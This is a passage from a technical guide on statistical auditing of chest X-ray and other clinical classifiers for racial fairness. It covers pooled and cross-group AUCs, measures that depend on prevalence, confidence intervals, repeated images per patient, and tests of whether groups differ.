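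In the normal-score example, group A's sick patients score higher than group B's healthy patients in 90% of pairs, but group B's sick patients score higher than group A's healthy patients in only 80%. Group A has 80% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones, so the weights are 0.64 for pairs within group A, 0.04 for pairs within group B and 0.16 for each kind of mixed pair. The pooled AUC is 0.854. The shift that makes the classifier miss ten more sick patients per 100 in group B lowers the pooled AUC by only 0.002, because the gain from one kind of mixed pair nearly offsets the loss from the other.

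When prevalence differs between groups, a shift in one group's scores can raise or lower the pooled AUC. Take two groups of equal size, each with an AUC of 0.856, where half of the first group and a tenth of the second have the finding. If the first group's scores are all higher by 1, the pooled AUC is 0.90, which is better than in either group. If they are all lower by 1, it is 0.75. The pooled AUC is higher in the first case because the scores also help separate the groups, and membership of the high-prevalence group is itself a clue to disease. This could happen with chest X-rays, because an image can reveal a patient's race and racial groups differ in how often they have each finding.

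A pooled comparison can also favor a model that does worse in every group. Suppose healthy patients score 0.1 and sick ones 0.2 in one group, while healthy patients score 0.3 and sick ones 0.4 in another. The ranking is perfect within each group, but a sick patient from the first always scores below a healthy one from the second, so with equal numbers the pooled AUC is 0.75. A second model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, both within and across groups, would have a higher pooled AUC but a lower AUC in each group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) proves that, for any k smaller than the total number of groups, one model can have the higher AUC in every mixture of up to k groups and the lower AUC when all the groups are mixed equally. Checking a few groups at a time may therefore not reveal the problem.

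### Cross-group AUCs

Kallus and Zhou proposed in 2019 that auditors report the mixed pairs separately, as the xAUC. For groups *m* and *n*, it is

xAUC(m, n) = P(R_i > R_j | Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0, G_i = m, G_j = n)

where R is a patient's score, Y is 1 for a patient with the finding and 0 otherwise, and G is the group. The normal-score example gives an xAUC of 0.90 for A's sick patients against B's healthy ones and 0.80 the other way round. The lower figure shows that group B's sick patients are at a disadvantage when everyone shares one threshold or one queue, which the equal within-group AUCs don't show.

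Borkan and colleagues, who studied software that flags abusive online comments, use three AUCs for each group. The first is the within-group AUC, which is 0.856 for group B. The second, 0.90 for group B, compares the group's negatives with the positives from everyone else (the "background"), and a low value points to false alarms in the group. The third, 0.80 for group B, compares the group's positives with the background's negatives, and a low value points to missed cases in the group.

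With *k* groups, the xAUC gives k² values, or 16 for four racial groups. Wang, Hong and colleagues propose a single number per group, the gAUC, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026). A group's gAUC covers every pair with at least one member from that group. They tested it on PREVENT, an equation that estimates a person's risk of heart attack and stroke, using the health records of 166,088 Americans. The within-group AUCs of Black, white and Asian patients were 0.772, 0.773 and 0.785. The gAUCs were 0.790, 0.789 and 0.710, so Asian patients had the lowest gAUC even though their within-group AUC was slightly higher than that of the other two groups.

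However, the gAUC treats a group's sick and healthy patients alike, so an advantage for one can offset a disadvantage for the other. In the normal-score example, the gAUC is 0.854 for group A and 0.851 for group B, which would suggest almost no difference. The direction of a difference in gAUC may also be hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues used a version based on the time until each person fell ill, Asian patients had a much higher value than the other two groups (0.840 against 0.765 and 0.767) instead of a much lower one.

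A gap between cross-group AUCs does not prove that a model is unfair either. In the earlier example with perfectly calibrated scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, group A's sick patients score higher than group B's healthy patients in 85% of pairs, counting ties as half, and group B's sick patients score higher than group A's healthy patients in 56%. The gap exists only because group A has more patients at high risk.

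### What equal AUCs leave open

Two ROC curves can have the same area and different shapes. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and healthy patients in both groups average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Group A's sick patients average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's sick patients average 2.37 with a standard deviation of 2, so some have obvious disease and others score like healthy patients. Both groups have an AUC of about 0.86.

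| FPR in both groups | TPR, group A | TPR, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 64% |
| 20% | 74% | 78% |
| 40% | 89% | 86% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 26%. A triage tool that must raise few false alarms works much better for group B. A tool for ruling out disease works better for group A, because a TPR of 95% requires accepting an FPR of 56% in group A and 82% in group B. Separate thresholds could equalize both error rates only at the point where the curves cross.

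The partial AUC is the area under the part of the curve that matters for a given use, such as FPRs from 0 to 10%. Dividing that area by the width of the range, here 0.10, gives the average TPR over the range. In this example, the average is 0.41 for group A and 0.62 for group B, a large gap that the full AUC does not show. The auditor needs to choose the range before looking at the results, since another range could reverse the comparison. The estimate is less precise than the full AUC because it depends on the few healthy patients with the highest scores. If one group's scores are lower overall, a shared threshold will put the groups in different parts of their curves, so a range that suits one group may not include the other's operating point.

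Case mix can create a difference in AUC or conceal one. Suppose a model's scores average 2 for severe effusions, 1 for mild ones and 0 for healthy images, all with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.92 for severe effusions and 0.76 for mild ones. If 80% of group A's effusions are severe and 40% of group B's are, the groups' AUCs are 0.89 and 0.82, although the model scores effusions of the same severity the same way in both groups. Now suppose the model does worse for group A, scoring its severe and mild effusions 0.3 lower on average than group B's. Group A's AUC is still higher, at 0.85, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model favors group A.

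*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* uses causal diagrams to identify when to expect such differences. If disease produces the features in the image and only its prevalence differs between groups, any model that does not take group membership as an input will have the same score distribution for sick patients in every group, and the same is true for healthy patients. If disease looks different between groups, even the best possible model may perform unequally. The paper suggests weighting patients to give the groups a similar make-up before comparing them. In the effusion example, giving group B the same 80% share of severe cases as group A raises its AUC to 0.89. The adjustment works only for characteristics that the auditor has recorded.

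A racial group's AUC is also a pooled AUC, because it mixes men and women, young and old, and patients with different insurance. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care, reports an overall sensitivity of 0.805 for Black patients. Among Black women, sensitivity was 0.944 and the AUC was 0.946 for those on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, compared with 0.400 and 0.774 for those in the "other insurance" category. The sensitivity of 0.400 is very uncertain because only five women in that category died, and the model correctly predicted two of the five deaths.

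Equal AUCs don't show that a model is calibrated in each group either. If a calibrated model's scores were halved in one group, patients there with a 30% chance of disease would score 0.15, but the group's AUC would stay the same. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, an article from the trade publication HealthManagement.org, recommends comparing AUCs between groups only alongside calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and lists four things as essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit (which weighs correct positive calls against false alarms), and a plot of the scores of patients with and without the outcome. Drawing the score plot for each racial group would show a shift like the one in the normal-score example.

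### Measures that change with prevalence

Some common measures, such as precision (the share of positive calls that are correct), can differ between groups even if the classifier has the same TPR and FPR in each. Suppose a classifier for effusion has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% for both white and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, where the prevalence is 27% for white patients and 16% for Black patients. Its precision would be about 69% for white patients and 53% for Black patients.

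| Measure | Prevalence 27% | Prevalence 16% |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% |
| Precision | 69% | 53% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Accuracy is higher for Black patients, while precision and F1 are higher for white patients, so an auditor could find a gap in either direction depending on the measure they chose. Accuracy is a weighted average of the rates of correct calls among sick patients (60%) and healthy patients (90%), so it rises where disease is rarer and more patients are healthy. Precision falls there because fewer patients are sick and more healthy patients can trigger false alarms. Precision is still worth reporting for each group, since radiologists can use it to judge how far to trust an alert, but a gap in precision is poor evidence that the model reads one group's images worse.

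The area under the precision-recall curve has the same problem of changing with prevalence. The curve plots precision against recall, another name for the TPR, as the threshold moves. With the score distributions of the normal example, the area is about 0.71 at a prevalence of 27% and 0.59 at 16%, while the AUC is 0.856 at both. Researchers often recommend this curve for rare findings, whose prevalence can vary several-fold between groups.

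Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox includes an alternative that rescales precision and recall to allow for prevalence π. Rescaled precision is (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision), which simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR. It is 0.83 for both groups in the table. Recall rescaled the same way is 0.75 for one group and 0.87 for the other, so the area under the new curve can still vary with prevalence. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against comparing the expected calibration error, a common summary of how far scores are from observed frequencies, because it depends on the number of images in the group.

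Sutariya and Petersen tested a classifier of malignant skin lesions and found that its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups. These differences mostly followed how common malignancy was in each. No difference in AUC was statistically significant.

### When a pooled value is not an average

*Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) defines a measure as collapsible if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The term comes from research on treatment effects, where the odds ratio is the standard example of a measure that isn't collapsible. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) describes an invented population in which the odds ratio is similar for women and men but almost twice as large for everyone together, even though nothing is wrong with the data.

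The same distinction applies to measures of a classifier at a shared threshold.

| Measure | Weight of each group in the pooled value |
|---|---|
| TPR | Its share of images with the finding |
| FPR | Its share of images without the finding |
| Accuracy | Its share of all images |
| Precision | Its share of positive calls |
| F1 | Its share of 2TP + FP + FN |
| Youden index, AUC, area under the precision-recall curve | None; the pooled value can be outside the range of the groups' values |

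The Youden index is in the last row because pooling weights the groups differently in its two parts. The pooled TPR weights each group by its share of the patients with the finding, and the pooled FPR by its share of those without it. Suppose group A has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 50%, and group B has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%, so the index is 0.40 in both. If group A has 80% of the patients with the finding and group B has 80% of those without it, the pooled TPR is 82%, the pooled FPR is 18% and the pooled index is 0.64.

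An auditor should therefore not use the pooled AUC as the standard for each group. In the example where two groups each had an AUC of 0.856 and the pooled AUC was 0.90, both would seem below average. Comparing each subgroup with all the remaining patients, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does, can cause the same error. If a third group with an AUC of 0.856 were compared with the first two pooled, it would appear four points worse, although the model ranks patients equally well within all three groups. Comparing the groups' own AUCs directly avoids this.

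## Confidence intervals for one group's error rates and AUC

In the invented example with ten X-rays per group, the TPR was 83% in group A, based on only six effusion images, and 50% in group B, based on only four. Detecting one more effusion in group B would have raised its TPR to 75%. A confidence interval shows how far a measured rate may be from the true rate because of which patients happened to be in the test set.

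### What a 95% interval means

Suppose a classifier detects effusion in 80% of a hospital's patients who have it. If many auditors each test it on a random 60 of these patients, most will count between 42 and 54 detections, not exactly 48. Each auditor can use their count to calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate. A method produces 95% intervals if about 95 in 100 auditors get an interval that contains the true 80%.

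The 95% therefore describes how the method performs over many samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, has no meaning for a single interval. An auditor who obtains an interval of 68% to 88% cannot conclude that the true TPR has a 95% chance of being within it. (A Bayesian credible interval allows that kind of statement, but it requires assuming beforehand which rates are plausible.) The auditor can reasonably say that the data fit a true TPR of 70% or 85% well and one of 60% poorly.

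The interval also reflects only chance in the selection of patients. If the labeling software marks effusion where there is none, or if the test patients are sicker than those the hospital usually serves, adding more data of the same kind narrows the interval without moving it toward the right value.

### The Wilson interval for a TPR or FPR

The simplest interval, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

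For a TPR, p̂ is the measured TPR and n is the number of patients with the finding. The square root is the standard error, and 95% of a normal distribution is within 1.96 standard errors of its center. The method is unreliable when the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a classifier detects 10 of 10 effusions, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, although ten patients are too few to establish that the TPR is exactly 100%.

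The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from the possible true rate instead of the measured one. It contains every true rate p for which p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of p. Solving that condition for p, with z = 1.96, gives

center = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

If the classifier detects 48 of 60 effusions, p̂ is 0.80 and z² is 3.84. The center is 0.832/1.064 = 0.782 and the half-width is 0.100, so the interval is 68% to 88%. The center is below 80% because the formula shifts the estimate toward 50%, and the shift shrinks as n grows. For 10 of 10 effusions, the interval is 72% to 100%.

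For the ten invented X-rays per group, the Wilson intervals are 44% to 97% for group A's TPR and 15% to 85% for group B's. *Beyond Demographic Balance* reported a sensitivity of 0.400 for one subgroup of Black women, based on two of five deaths. Its Wilson interval is 12% to 77%.

The Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals are also common. Agresti-Coull adds about two detected and two missed patients to the data and then applies the Wald formula, which again gives 68% to 88% for 48 of 60. Clopper-Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities and tends to be wider than necessary. *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) recommends either Wilson or Agresti-Coull over Wald in moderately large samples, and proposes a new interval for small samples with rates of at most 10% or at least 90%. FPRs are often that low, but most groups have so many images without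 the finding that the choice of method matters little.

The same formulas work for the FPR if n is the number of patients without the finding. A group's TPR and FPR can therefore differ greatly in precision. Lotfinia and colleagues count 2,746 scans of Black patients in the CheXpert test set that Glocker and colleagues used. Of these, 312 have the "no finding" label and 2,434 do not. If every scan came from a different patient, a TPR of 80% would have a margin of about ±4.4 percentage points, and an FPR of 20% would have a margin of about ±1.6 points.

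### How many patients with the finding an audit needs

The confidence interval for a group's TPR depends on how many of its patients have the finding and how many of those the classifier detects, not on the size of the group. If the classifier detects 48 of a group's 60 patients with effusion, the interval is 68% to 88% whether the group has 600 patients or 60,000.

To plan an audit, the auditor can solve the Wald formula for n:

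n = 1.96² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / margin²

With an expected TPR of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 patients with the finding. If 10% of the group has it, the auditor needs some 2,460 patients from that group. (The Wilson interval for 80% of 246 is 74.6% to 84.5%, so the simpler formula is good enough for planning.)

| Margin at a TPR of 80% | Patients with the finding | Patients in the group, 10% prevalence | Patients in the group, 2% prevalence |
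|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 620 | 3,100 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 12,300 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 34,150 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 15,370 | 76,850 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients. An auditor who doesn't know what TPR to expect can assume 50%, which gives the widest interval. A margin of 5 points then requires 385 patients with the finding.

These numbers apply to each group separately, so the smallest group determines the size of the audit. Black patients account for 7% of the scans in CheXpert. If a group makes up that share of patients, an audit that enrolls patients as they arrive needs about 35,000 in all to include 2,460 from the group. Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert sample has only 2,904 Black patients, including those whose images trained the model. For a finding with 10% prevalence, an auditor would have to keep 85% of them out of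 training to measure the TPR to within 5 points. An audit can instead recruit extra patients from small groups, as long as it reports each group separately or reweights the groups before pooling them.

### Intervals for the AUC

An AUC depends on both the patients with the finding and those without it, so its variance (the square of the standard error) has two parts. The method that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 estimates both parts from the scores. For each image with the finding, it calculates the share of images without the finding that score lower. For each image without the finding, it calculates the share of images with the finding that score higher. Ties count as half, and the average of either list is the AUC. Then

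variance of AUC = S₁/n₁ + S₀/n₀

where S₁ is the variance of the shares for the n₁ images with the finding and S₀ is the variance of the shares for the n₀ images without it.

In group A of the invented X-rays, five of the six images with effusion have a share of 1 and the sixth has a share of 0.5, so S₁ is 0.042. The four images without effusion have shares of 5/6, 5/6, 1 and 1, so S₀ is 0.009. The variance is 0.042/6 + 0.009/4 = 0.0093, and the standard error is 0.096. The 95% confidence interval is 0.92 ± 1.96 × 0.096, or 0.73 to 1.11, although an AUC cannot be higher than 1.

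Hanley and McNeil's 1982 method needs only the AUC, written A here, and the two counts:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random images with the finding both score higher than one image without it, and Q₂ is the probability that one image with the finding scores higher than two without it. If the scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). An auditor can therefore estimate an interval for a published AUC without the individual scores.

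For example, a group of 600 patients with 10% prevalence and an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of 0.062. Increasing only the number of patients without the finding from 540 to 5,400 reduces the margin to 0.061, whereas increasing only the number with the finding from 60 to 600 reduces it to 0.022. The number of patients in the smaller class limits the precision of the AUC, just as the number of patients with the finding limits the precision of the TPR.

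The formula can underestimate the variance if the scores are far from the distribution it assumes. Lotfinia and colleagues simulated studies in which every group had the same AUC and tested for differences using the Hanley-McNeil variance. In the worst setting, where each image with the finding scored either above or below all the images without it, 31.4% of the tests were significant at the 5% level. An alternative is an upper bound on the variance, A(1 − A) divided by the smaller of the two counts, which holds for any continuous distribution of scores. With this bound, at most 8.6% of the tests were false alarms. The bound widens the margin in the example from 0.062 to 0.090.

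Another variant, proposed by Newcombe in 2006, replaces both counts in the numerator of the Hanley-McNeil formula with their average. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) compared the methods on simulated samples of 50, 100 and 200 patients, with 10,000 samples per setting. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true AUC when no data were missing.

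| True AUC | DeLong | Hanley-McNeil | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.90 | 91.4% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.95 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| 0.99 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

DeLong's method does worst when the sample is small and the AUC is high. At an AUC of 0.99, few images with the finding score below any image without it, and the estimated variance depends on those few. If a small group has none, its estimated AUC is 1, the estimated variance is zero and the interval is a single point at 1. This can easily happen to a small racial group in an otherwise large audit. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses DeLong's method by default but switches to Newcombe's for groups of 50 images or fewer and for groups with an AUC of exactly 1.

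Another remedy keeps DeLong's variance but calculates the interval on the logit scale, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), where values have no upper limit, and converts the ends back. The standard error on that scale is the original one divided by AUC(1 − AUC). For group A, the interval becomes 0.48 to 0.99, so ten X-rays are too few to rule out a classifier that does no better than guessing. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) reports simulations in which these intervals had coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 patients. The paper also gives a sample-size formula. If the true AUC is 0.90, a study needs 412 patients, half of them with the finding, to have an 80% chance that the lower end of the interval is above 0.85.

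### Coverage on real imaging tasks

Simulations like Cho and colleagues' assume tidy score distributions, whereas André and colleagues started from real models. Their classification experiments covered 12 tasks, including pleural effusion in CheXpert, with 19 trained models per task. For each of the 228 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They drew as many as 10,000 artificial test sets of each size, calculated a confidence interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. The test sets had 10 to 250 cases, and up to 5,000 for some measures.

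They tested the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals for accuracy, and three kinds of bootstrap for every measure. They did not test DeLong's or Hanley and McNeil's method. A bootstrap draws many samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the measure for each one. The percentile bootstrap uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval. The basic bootstrap reflects those ends around the original estimate. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap adjusts the percentiles to allow for bias and skew.

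- With 10 cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy had coverage close to 95% in the median combination, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. The difference was negligible from about 25 cases on.
- The Wald interval performed poorly, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.
- The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable across measures. The basic bootstrap was usually the worst. BCa did better than the percentile bootstrap for AUC and F1 in small samples but failed badly for medians. It is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library.

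Accuracy and the TPR are both proportions, so the results for accuracy should also apply to the TPR if "cases" means patients with the finding.

Confidence intervals reached good coverage with fewer cases than they needed to be usefully narrow. The percentile bootstrap reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 cases for the AUC and 50 for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class. But a classification measure typically needed about 250 cases for an interval 0.10 wide, or plus or minus 5 percentage points. This is close to the 246 cases given by the planning formula. Balanced accuracy needed about 1,000 cases for an interval 0.05 wide, and the AUC interval was still wider than that at 1,000 cases.

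The intervals had poor coverage mostly on imbalanced data. With 50 cases, every combination in which the percentile bootstrap had unusually poor coverage for accuracy came from an imbalanced dataset, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. One skin-lesion dataset had only 2% of its images in the rarer class, so a sample of 50 would contain about one of them. The same problem arises when a finding is rare in a racial subgroup, and no interval method solves it.

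### Several images of one patient

These formulas all assume that the images are independent, but hospitals X-ray some patients repeatedly. Lotfinia and colleagues' test sets have about four images per patient in MIMIC-CXR and three in CheXpert. If a classifier misses an effusion because of a patient's anatomy or a pacemaker, it will probably miss it in that patient's next X-ray too. Repeated X-rays of one patient therefore provide less information about the error rate than the same number of X-rays from different patients.

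The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on two images of the same patient. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results for different patients, and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect. For example, if 100 patients have three images with effusion each and the TPR is 80%, the margin is 4.5 points with ρ = 0. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2, the effective sample size is 150 and the margin is 6.4 points. With ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 100, the number of patients, and the margin is 7.8 points.

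The interval is even wider when patients have unequal numbers of images. The m in the formula then becomes the sum of the squared numbers of images per patient divided by the total number of images. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients have one image each and the other ten, perhaps after weeks in intensive care, have 21 each. The totals are still 300 images and 100 patients, but m is now 15. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 8, the effective sample size is about 38 and the margin is almost 13 points.

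One solution is to keep a single image per patient. Sutariya and Petersen did this with MIMIC-CXR, choosing one of the images with the most disease labels for each patient. Keeping one image per patient makes the simple formulas valid but discards most of the data, and choosing images by their labels changes the case mix.

The patient-level bootstrap keeps all the images. It takes these steps:

1. Fix the trained model and the threshold, and list the test patients with their race and the score and label of every image.
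2. Draw patients at random with replacement until the new sample has as many patients as the test set. Include all of a patient's images each time that patient comes up, so someone drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate each group's TPR, FPR and AUC on the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the values of each measure and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of its interval.

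Suppose a group has three patients with effusion. The classifier detects it in all four images of patient P, misses it in the only image of patient Q and detects it in the only image of patient R, so the TPR is 5 out of 6, or 83%. A bootstrap that resamples patients might draw P, P and Q, which gives 8 out of 9, or 89%, or it might draw Q, Q and R, which gives 1 out of 3, or 33%. The estimate depends heavily on whether P is in the sample, and a bootstrap that resampled single images would mostly fail to reflect this.

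Some bootstrap samples may contain no patient with the finding from a small group, which leaves that group's TPR and AUC undefined. Lotfinia and colleagues discarded such samples. When they divided patients by hospital, X-ray view and age as well as race, a median of only 258 of 1,000 samples were usable for the AUC. Sutariya and Petersen instead draw cases with and without the finding separately in small groups, so that every sample has both. The bootstrap also fails if the classifier detects every positive case in a group, because every sample then gives a TPR of 100%. In that situation, the Wilson formula with the effective sample size in place of n is a better choice.

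### What happens when auditors count images

Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often an audit finds false racial differences when it treats images as independent. They shuffled the recorded race among the test patients, giving all of a patient's images the same new race. Any difference between the shuffled groups was then due to chance, so a sound test at the 5% level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. They shuffled 100 times and tested 13 findings with two models each time. One version of the test resampled patients, and the other was based on the number of images.

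| Measure | Falsely significant, images counted as independent | Falsely significant, patients resampled |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Sensitivity (TPR) | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| AUC | 13.3% | 6.2% |

With image counts, the FPR test thus wrongly found a difference about half the time when the groups did not differ. Resampling patients brought the tests' false alarm rates close to 5%, though the rates for sensitivity and AUC were still slightly too high. With image counts, some of the AUC test's excess false alarms may come from its use of the Hanley-McNeil variance rather than from repeated images.

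Repeated images of the same patient probably affect the FPR most because most images lack any given finding, so a patient with many X-rays contributes many of them to the FPR and few to the TPR. When the researchers resampled patients instead of counting images, the difference that chance alone would produce in the real racial, sex, age and insurance groups was 2.10 times as large for the FPR, 1.44 times for the TPR and 1.18 times for the AUC. The design effect multiplies the variance, so squaring these ratios gives design effects of roughly 4.4, 2.1 and 1.4. An auditor who has only published counts of chest X-rays could use these design effects as a crude correction.

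### Patients, training seeds and thresholds

The intervals so far account only for which patients happened to be in the test set. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* states that DeLong's method assumes the model is trained and fixed. But a group's error rates also depend on the random seed used in training and on the validation patients used to set the threshold.

The random seed determines, for example, the order in which a model sees the training images, so training the same model again with another seed gives slightly different scores. To measure this variation, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times on the same training data, tested all five versions on the same test images, and reported the average with a 95% interval. For MIMIC-CXR, the AUC averaged over 14 labels was 0.834 ± 0.001.

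An interval over seeds leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. Suppose five versions of a model detect 47, 48, 48, 48 and 49 of the same 60 effusions in a group. Their average TPR is 80%, and an interval calculated from the five results is about 78.5% to 81.5%. The Wilson interval for 48 of 60 is 68% to 88%. Training a hundred versions would narrow the interval over seeds further, but the group would still have only 60 patients with effusion, who might all be unusually easy or difficult cases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that one of their age groups had only 37 images from which to estimate an FPR. With a measured FPR of about 20%, a Wilson interval based on 37 images would be roughly 10% to 35%, however well the five versions agreed.

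The threshold adds uncertainty to the error rates because it is an estimate. In the normal-score example, suppose a developer sets a threshold for 80% sensitivity in group A using 100 validation images with the finding. The threshold is the 20th percentile of those images' scores, so it varies with the sample. The true sensitivity at the chosen threshold could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and the FPR anywhere from 18% to 37%. The AUC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

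The sources of uncertainty that belong in the interval depend on what the auditor wants to know. A hospital that has bought a trained model with a fixed threshold needs to include only the uncertainty from test patients, since the model and the threshold will not change. André and colleagues study this case and treat the variability of a whole training procedure as a separate problem. A researcher who claims that a training method treats groups unequally also needs to train the model with several random seeds. In each round of the patient-level bootstrap, the researcher can redraw the test patients and pick one of the trained versions at random. If each hospital will set its own threshold, every round should also redraw the validation patients and choose the threshold again before calculating the error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues kept the classifier and the threshold fixed while resampling,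 so their intervals apply to the particular models they trained.

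## Testing whether two or more groups differ

An audit usually gives a confidence interval for each group, and many readers conclude that two groups don't differ if their intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this as a common misreading of intervals.

Suppose a classifier detects 528 of 600 effusions in group A and 120 of 150 in group B. The TPR is 88% in group A (Wilson interval 85% to 90%) and 80% in group B (73% to 86%). The intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference in TPR is 1.7 to 15.5 percentage points, so equal TPRs fit the data poorly.

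### An interval for the difference

Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals. If *d* is the measured gap p_A − p_B, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of each group's interval, then

lower end = d − √((p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)²)

upper end = d + √((u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)²)

The true gap is smaller than the measured one if group A's true TPR is lower than measured or group B's is higher. In the example, group A's confidence interval extends 2.8 points below its estimate, and group B's extends 5.6 points above its estimate. The square root of the sum of the squares of these distances is 6.3, so the lower end of the interval for the gap is 8 − 6.3 = 1.7 points. Checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap is equivalent to adding the distances instead, which gives 8.4 points, slightly more than the measured gap of 8. This check is too strict because both estimates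 are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions at once.

If group B had only 60 patients with effusion and the classifier detected 48 of them, the gap would still be 8 points, but its interval would run from −0.7 to 20.0. The difference would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level, because the interval includes zero. But the data would also be compatible with a classifier that misses 20 more effusions per 100 in group B, so the nonsignificant result doesn't show that the classifier is safe for group B. The fact that group B's TPR of 80% is outside group A's interval of 85% to 90% doesn't establish a difference either, because this comparison ignores the uncertainty in group B's estimate.

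When two groups consist of different patients, the standard error of the difference between their AUCs is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If the AUCs are 0.86 and 0.82 with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.025, the 95% interval for the gap is −0.01 to 0.09. Sutariya and Petersen warn that most guidance on comparing classifiers is about two models tested on the same images, which needs different methods. If patients have several images each, the gap can be calculated in every round of the patient-level bootstrap, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those gaps form the interval.

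### How strict the overlap rule is

Suppose two groups' estimates have the same standard error, *s*. Each 95% interval extends 1.96*s* on either side of its estimate, so the intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 3.92*s*. The standard error of the gap is √2 × *s*, so the gap must exceed 3.92/√2 = 2.77 of its own standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96. When the groups are truly equal, chance produces a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time. An auditor who waits for the intervals to separate is therefore testing at the 0.6% level and will miss many real differences that a 5% test would find.

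Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* support this calculation. In a typical setting, 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of 10,000 simulations, while 84% intervals overlapped in 95.4%. Checking whether 84% intervals overlap is therefore roughly a 5% test.

The rule changes when the standard errors are unequal, as they usually are when one racial group is much larger than another. In the example with 600 and 150 patients, treating the groups as different only when their 95% intervals don't overlap is a test at about the 1% level. If one group's standard error were negligible, it would be a test at the 5% level. Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, reanalyzed a survey experiment with 30 pairs of estimates. Checking whether 95% intervals overlapped led to the wrong conclusion for seven pairs. Using 84% intervals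 led to the right conclusion for all 30, but the false alarm rate of that method would have ranged from 4.7% to 7.9% depending on the pair. For an audit, publishing the confidence interval for each gap is simpler.

### The gap between the best and worst groups

Audits of several groups often report the gap between the highest and lowest values. This gap can't be negative, and it is above zero even if the classifier works equally well for every group, because chance puts some group at the top and another at the bottom.

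If four groups have the same true TPR and each group's estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by 4.1 points on average. This gap grows with the number of groups, as the next table shows for normally distributed estimates with the same standard error.

| Equal groups | Average best-worst gap (points) | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time (points) |
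|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 9.7 |

An auditor who divides patients by race and sex will therefore tend to find a larger gap than one who divides them by race alone, even when the groups don't really differ. Splitting the same patients into more groups also makes each group smaller and its standard error larger, which tends to widen the gap further.

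Testing only the two groups with the best and worst results out of four is also misleading, because an ordinary 5% test of that pair is significant about 20% of the time when all four groups are actually equal.

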